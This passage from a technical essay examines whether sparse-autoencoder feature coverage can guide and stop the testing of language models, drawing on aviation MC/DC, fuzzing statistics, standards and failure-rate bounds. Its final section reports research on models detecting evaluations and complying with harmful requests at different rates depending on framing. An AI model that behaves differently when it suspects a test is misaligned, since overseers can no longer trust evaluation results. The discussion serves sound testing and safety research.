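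A concept may also be so rare in an autoencoder's training text that no feature represents it. The coverage score then has no unit for that concept, so missing tests of it don't show up as a gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which changing the sample of training text and giving more weight to poorly reconstructed examples improved access to rare concepts, which suggests that ordinary training leaves some of them out. Anthropic reported that even its autoencoder with 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, was orders of magnitude short of a complete set.

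Synthetic data allow a direct check of an autoencoder's features because researchers know which patterns they put in. In one experiment the survey describes, an autoencoder that kept 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of the 128 patterns, but one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. Real language models are very different from this synthetic setup, and 50 is not a bad setting in general. Still, a test suite could cover every feature of the second autoencoder even though about three quarters of the patterns have no matching feature.

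Filtering features by the quality of their labels adds another source of variation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels with four automatic methods and varied the text corpus, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. With three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features from one random sample overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The labels stayed similar, so this is mainly a problem for testers who count only features with high scores.

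### Writing a test for a chosen feature

Once testers have a list of uncovered features, they need to write tests that activate them. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, compared ways to write such tests for 205 hand-picked features from Gemma and Llama models. They gave GPT-4o a feature's description and its strongest known examples, and asked for a text that would activate the feature strongly. They also tried a search that uses the model's gradients to replace words, with a second model rewriting the less important words to keep the text fluent.

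GPT-4o's text activated the feature more strongly than the strongest example from a text corpus for only 17.3% of features, compared with 96.9% for the gradient search with rewriting. Coverage requires much less than this, and GPT-4o may have activated many of the other features less strongly. Tian and colleagues asked only whether a feature was active, and their figures suggest that a language model usually succeeds on common features.

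One of the failures involved a feature with a misleading description. The feature mostly responded to the number 1, so GPT-4o wrote about the wrong thing. The gradient search ignores the description, so it found inputs that activated the feature strongly. But a tester who uses such a search to raise coverage may only be finding words that turn the feature on, and the resulting prompt may not test the ability named in the label. Graham and colleagues found that gradient methods can exploit shortcuts. In a separate task about a healthcare plan, their search made "rash" a likely next word by mentioning shingles, which relies on the wrong meaning of "rash".

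### Failures at equal suite size

Neither the Qwen Team nor Li and colleagues tested whether suites that cover more features reveal more failures than other suites of the same size. The experiment with 200 examples comes closest, since it varies coverage while keeping size fixed. But it measures how much a model learns from the examples, and good training examples aren't necessarily ones the model currently gets wrong.

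The Qwen Team has scored 26 checkpoints on 17 benchmarks and can record the features for every question, so it already has most of the data to test directly whether suites that activate more features expose more failures. For one checkpoint and one benchmark, it could draw 1,000 random suites of 200 questions and correlate the number of features each suite activates with the number of wrong answers. Repeating this with autoencoders of two widths would show whether the result depends on the size of the dictionary. As with the model gaps in Competency Gaps, the team would also have to check that the suites with more features didn't just contain harder questions. Even if the correlation held, a tester would want to know whether choosing questions by features finds more failures than choosing those on which the model is least certain.

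## Can internal coverage say when to stop testing a language model?

According to Guo and colleagues, coverage-guided testing of a neural network usually ends when the coverage score reaches a preset threshold or the computing budget runs out. Running out of budget gives no information about the model. Reaching a threshold could justify stopping, but only under three conditions.

A tester can use a coverage score to decide when to stop only if it meets three conditions. First, it needs a finite total that is known in advance, since otherwise "90% covered" has no meaning. NLC has no maximum, so it fails this condition. Second, the score has to rise gradually, unlike neuron coverage at a low threshold, which 2,500 inputs from one class can almost fill. The third condition is the hardest to meet. There has to be a known link between the units still uncovered and the failures still undiscovered,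 because those failures will affect people who use the model after testing stops. Guo and colleagues describe this link as an assumption behind coverage-guided testing.

Engineers have two ways to decide when to stop testing ordinary software. Aviation engineers work towards a fixed coverage target. In fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, testers often can't count all the units to cover, so they estimate how much they have yet to find.

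### Coverage targets in aviation software

Guidance for the most safety-critical aircraft software calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a true-or-false expression that controls what the program does next, and its conditions are the parts of that expression. For every condition, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the decision's outcome.

Suppose a program opens the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, if the plane is on the ground and at least one of the two pilots has pulled a lever. (The rule is made up.)

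| Test | On the ground | Captain pulls | First officer pulls | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the plane is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the captain's lever, and tests 3 and 4 only in the first officer's lever. These four of the eight possible combinations achieve full MC/DC. A decision with 20 conditions needs at least 21 tests, compared with about a million to try every combination. The total to be covered is known from the code, and no single test can achieve full coverage.

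The coverage score's link to failures comes mostly from how engineers use it. They first write tests from the software's requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests missed. A missed condition means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program contains code nobody asked for. Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, argue that requirements-based tests and structural coverage together give confidence that the requirements describe both what the software does and what it doesn't do. They add that passing every requirements-based test with full structural coverage still doesn't guarantee code without errors. For example, if the reversers should also stay shut above a certain speed and nobody wrote that down, all four tests pass and the program is still wrong.

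Ashmore and Banks also explain why the method suits ordinary code. Engineers can break a requirement down until they reach small units whose behaviour follows closely from the code's structure. They don't write individual neurons to meet requirements, so a tester can't infer from an uncovered neuron which requirement or test is missing. An uncovered sparse-autoencoder feature can at least suggest a missing requirement or test if its label is accurate.

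Researchers have also adapted MC/DC directly to neural networks. Under sign-sign coverage, a pair of neurons in adjacent layers is covered when both neurons change sign between two tests and every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign. Two layers of 768 neurons have 589,824 such pairs, so the total is finite, and natural inputs will rarely leave the signs of the other 767 neurons unchanged. But in the 2020 experiment on image classifiers, suites with more adversarial images tended to have lower sign-sign coverage. A coverage score can therefore have a known total and rise slowly, and still be a bad reason to stop testing.

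### How fuzzing estimates what it hasn't found

A large program can have more paths through its code than anyone can list, so testers can't calculate what percentage they have covered. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks when it is safe to stop a fuzzer that has found no bugs, and proposes estimating the remaining risk statistically.

*STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", borrows statistics from ecology. It treats each path through the program as a species and each test input as a sample. U is the probability that the next input discovers a new species, and the sample coverage is C = 1 − U.

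The simplest estimate of U uses the latest discovery. If it took m inputs to find, U is about 1/m. In one fuzzing campaign, this gave about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours, or one new path per 50 million inputs. The estimate is unreliable because it depends on a single gap between discoveries, and *STADS* finds that the median of the last 11 gaps is unreliable too. The framework instead offers the Good-Turing estimator, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which his colleague I. J. Good published:

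U ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far, and f₁ is the number of species that exactly one input has triggered. If many species have appeared only once, many more probably haven't appeared at all.

### Ten thousand prompts

The same method works for features. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from the requests a language model is likely to receive, and records which sparse-autoencoder features each prompt activates. Forty features activate on exactly one prompt each.

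Each of those 40 features was equally likely to appear in any of the 10,000 prompts, so on average 40/10,000 = 0.004 of them appear in the last one. A feature that appears only in the last prompt was new when the tester reached it. The next prompt should bring new features at nearly the same rate, about one every 250 prompts. Because a prompt can activate several new features at once, 0.004 is the expected number of new features, and the probability of activating at least one can't be higher. The sample coverage is therefore at least 99.6%.

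A sample coverage of 99.6% doesn't mean the tests have covered 99.6% of the features. Here are two ways the tester could arrive at the same 40 features.

| | Unseen features are rare | Unseen features are very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a prompt activates a given one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Number still unseen | about 40 | about 4,000 |
| New features expected from the next prompt | 0.004 | 0.004 |
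| Features expected in exactly two prompts | about 20 | usually none |
| Extra prompts needed to cut the rate to 0.001 | about 14,000 | about 1.4 million |

If the tests had already activated 20,000 features, the second case would mean that they had missed a sixth of the 24,000 reachable features. The number of features that appear exactly twice helps to tell the cases apart, but features vary widely in how rare they are, and the rarest almost never appear in a sample. The estimator is much better at predicting whether the next prompt will activate new features than at estimating the total number of reachable features, which a coverage percentage requires.

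Suppose also that the model answered all 10,000 prompts acceptably. If each prompt independently has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^10,000

The chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million requests. This rate is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For any large number of tests n without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

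A service with a million requests a day could therefore produce 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one per million would take about three million prompts without a failure. A single failure in the original 10,000 prompts would raise the bound to about 474 per million.

The two estimates can vary independently. In these three made-up campaigns, each tester ran 10,000 prompts.

| Campaign | Features seen once | New features expected per prompt | Failures | Failure rate per million |
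|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.004 | 0 | probably below 300 |
| B | 40 | 0.004 | 200 | about 20,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0 | probably below 300 |

A tester who stopped when discoveries fell to 0.004 per prompt would treat A and B alike, although the model in B fails on one request in 50. The tester in C might continue, since about one prompt in five still produces a discovery, but that tester has the same evidence about failures as the tester in A.

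### Could the discovery rate limit the failure rate?

The discovery rate would be an upper bound on the failure rate if every future failure had to activate a feature that no test had activated. In fuzzing, this is a reasonable approximation for crashes, because a crash cuts the run short and so usually produces a new path. It is less reasonable for language models, because a model probably uses much the same features when it adds two numbers wrongly as when it adds two others correctly.

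Even if the assumption held, it wouldn't help in campaign A. A discovery rate of 0.004 would limit failures to 4,000 per million, which is 13 times the limit the tester already has from seeing no failures.

Counting features doesn't require anyone to mark the answers, so a tester who can mark only 10,000 answers might still be able to run a million prompts. If 40 features appeared exactly once in that million, the discovery rate would be 40 per million, well below the 300 per million from the marked answers. Coverage could therefore supply evidence with less effort than marking, but only if someone showed that failures nearly always activate new features.

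It would be fairly easy to test whether failures activate new features more often than correct answers do. A researcher could set aside a large set of correctly answered prompts, then take equal numbers of new failures and new correct answers and compare how often each group activates a feature that the set never did. The closest existing evidence is discouraging. Ren and colleagues found that, under the range and boundary criteria, failures and harmless noise produced previously uncovered neuron activations almost equally often.

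### When the tests are a poor sample of use

Both estimates assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real use. If 5% of real requests are in a language that the tests leave out, and the model fails on 2% of those, the true failure rate is at least 1,000 per million, more than three times the bound. The estimate of 0.004 new features would also be wrong for these users.

Near-duplicate prompts cause a similar problem. Ten thousand prompts made from 100 templates may behave more like 100 independent tests, which would raise the bound to about 3%, or 30,000 per million. The original bound also doubles, from 300 to 600 per million, if an automatic judge misses half of the failures. Testers often use a second model as the judge, but the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) cautions that this can reproduce similar biases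 or errors.

Good-Turing estimation assumes that test prompts are independent samples from the distribution of prompts the model will receive in use. Coverage-guided generation deliberately breaks this assumption by altering earlier prompts to make later ones, so the estimate would describe the generator's prompts rather than those users write. Attackers also break it, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it a thousand times.

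Any evidence also no longer applies once the developer changes the model. ISTQB treats an updated model as a new system that typically needs a fresh round of testing. A retrained autoencoder would have different features, so the tester couldn't simply add the new coverage to the old.

### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), a technical report from the two main international standards organisations, lists six coverage measures for neural networks, including neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage. The measures and a sub-section on their effectiveness take up less than two pages.

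The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, objects that the report doesn't explain how valid these measures are for different kinds of input or network. It also notes that the report counts a neuron as activated when its output is above zero. A sigmoid function's output is always above zero, so a manufacturer whose network uses sigmoids throughout could report 100% coverage after a single test. The institute advises auditors not to ask for the report.

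ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems*, first published in November 2025, applies the general software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on the risks of the particular system. It gives specialist coverage measures a sub-section of at most two pages. Other parts of the series cover red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and systems that generate text from prompts. In a risk-based approach, testers stop when they judge the remaining risk acceptable. A coverage percentage can support that judgement only if they know how it relates to the risk.

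ISTQB's April 2026 syllabus teaches NC, KMNC and NBC as ways to find parts of a network that tests haven't exercised, and notes that few commercial tools support them. ISTQB warns that structural coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a network will handle real-world variation, because a network can learn misleading correlations and activate correctly for the wrong reasons. Testers should therefore also use other methods, such as adversarial testing.

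The syllabus also describes NBC as the share of neurons that leave their training range at either end, whereas Ma and colleagues count the two ends separately. A suite that pushes every neuron above its range and none below would score 100% by ISTQB's wording and 50% by the original formula. A standard that set a target for NBC would have to settle such details first.

ISTQB asks for statistical evidence that a system meets a safety threshold, based on a large enough sample of scenarios from real operating conditions and measures such as confidence intervals. The bound of 300 failures per million is evidence of this kind.

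Coverage targets are best established in aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still changing its guidance on machine learning. EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI in March 2024 and opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026, with a deadline of 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, whether the data are representative, and whether the model generalises and is robust.

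These questions are about coverage of operating conditions instead of neurons. For a system that helps planes avoid collisions, engineers can list the relevant quantities, such as distance, difference in altitude and closing speed. Dividing each of these three ranges into ten gives 1,000 combinations, each describing a situation that a pilot would recognise. A chatbot has no such list. ISTQB calls this the "input explosion problem", because a language model's behaviour depends on the user's prompt, any system prompt, the earlier conversation and several settings. Features are attractive partly because they can be listed, unlike the inputs.

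Issue 02 gives evidence from inside the model a role under explainability. EASA expects the explanations that engineers and certification authorities need during development to help, among other things, to show that a system has no unintended behaviours. In ordinary software, MC/DC helps with this by exposing code that no requirement accounts for. EASA acknowledges that its development process may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough, and calls explainability methods a key area of current research.

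### Closed models

A company that sells access to a language model typically returns text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states. An outsider can send such a model 10,000 prompts, mark the answers and calculate the bound on the failure rate, but can't calculate any coverage score that depends on hidden states.

Even with open weights, a tester who wants to count features has to train a sparse autoencoder first for most models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models from seven families but concentrated their analysis of internals on two small Gemma models, partly because suitable sparse autoencoders already existed for them.

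Someone who can't see inside a closed model could run the same prompts through an open model and count the features they activate. This might help remove near-duplicate prompts, since Li and colleagues found that data generated from one model's features were useful for training another. But it wouldn't show which internal states the closed model reached.

Alternatively, the developer could run the outsider's prompts and report the coverage. But the result depends on the autoencoder, the layer and the rule for counting a feature as active, and a developer under pressure to reach a target could choose settings that make it easier. A regulator would need access to the model to detect this.

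EASA's questions for aviation authorities include what audit access they need, what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. A regulator can enforce a failure-rate target more easily than a coverage target, because it can check the failure rate with its own prompts.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues asked their 37 models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

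Much of this ability depended on the prompt's format. A second experiment separately varied whether a prompt looked like a benchmark question and whether its purpose was evaluation. The best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well fell to about chance. Testers can therefore make tests harder to recognise by writing them like ordinary requests.

They also measured whether the wording around a request changes how models behave. They gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings, and had a language model judge whether the answers complied.

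| Framing | Average share of harmful requests that models complied with |
|---|---|
| original request | 18.0% |
| "this is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| a grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Nayan and colleagues argue that benchmark results overstate how safely models behave in use. The table supports this only in part. Models complied less often when the prompt mentioned a grader, as expected if they behave better under observation, but they complied least when the prompt described the situation as real. Users rarely say that their situation is real, so neither framing represents ordinary use well. In another experiment, one model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the task was presented as real and 10.7% when it was hypothetical. If a hypothetical task resembles a test more than a real one does, this model looks less safe in tests than in use.

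The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict, but its size is a serious problem for any stopping rule. Adding a sentence about a grader moved the average by 4.8 percentage points, or 48,000 per million, which is 160 times the bound of 300 per million that a tester gets from 10,000 prompts without a failure. Running more prompts with the same framing would tighten the bound but would not correct this error.

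Internal measurements may help testers decide when to stop. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts so heavily that models did worse than chance when asked to distinguish evaluation from real use. Simple classifiers trained on the models' hidden states could still tell the two apart, with an area under the curve above 0.98. If the hidden states differ this clearly, some features probably respond to test-like text, and a suite of benchmark questions could cover those while missing features that are common in real conversations.

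A developer could check whether the tests are a good sample of real use by comparing the features they activate with those that real requests activate. If another test prompt would activate 0.004 new features on average but a real request activates 0.05, the tests are a poor sample, so the bound on the failure rate doesn't apply to users' requests. The check doesn't need marked answers, but it needs access to the model's internals and its users' requests, which usually only the developer has. A close match would be weaker evidence that the bound applies, because a model could activate the same features in both settings and still act differently.
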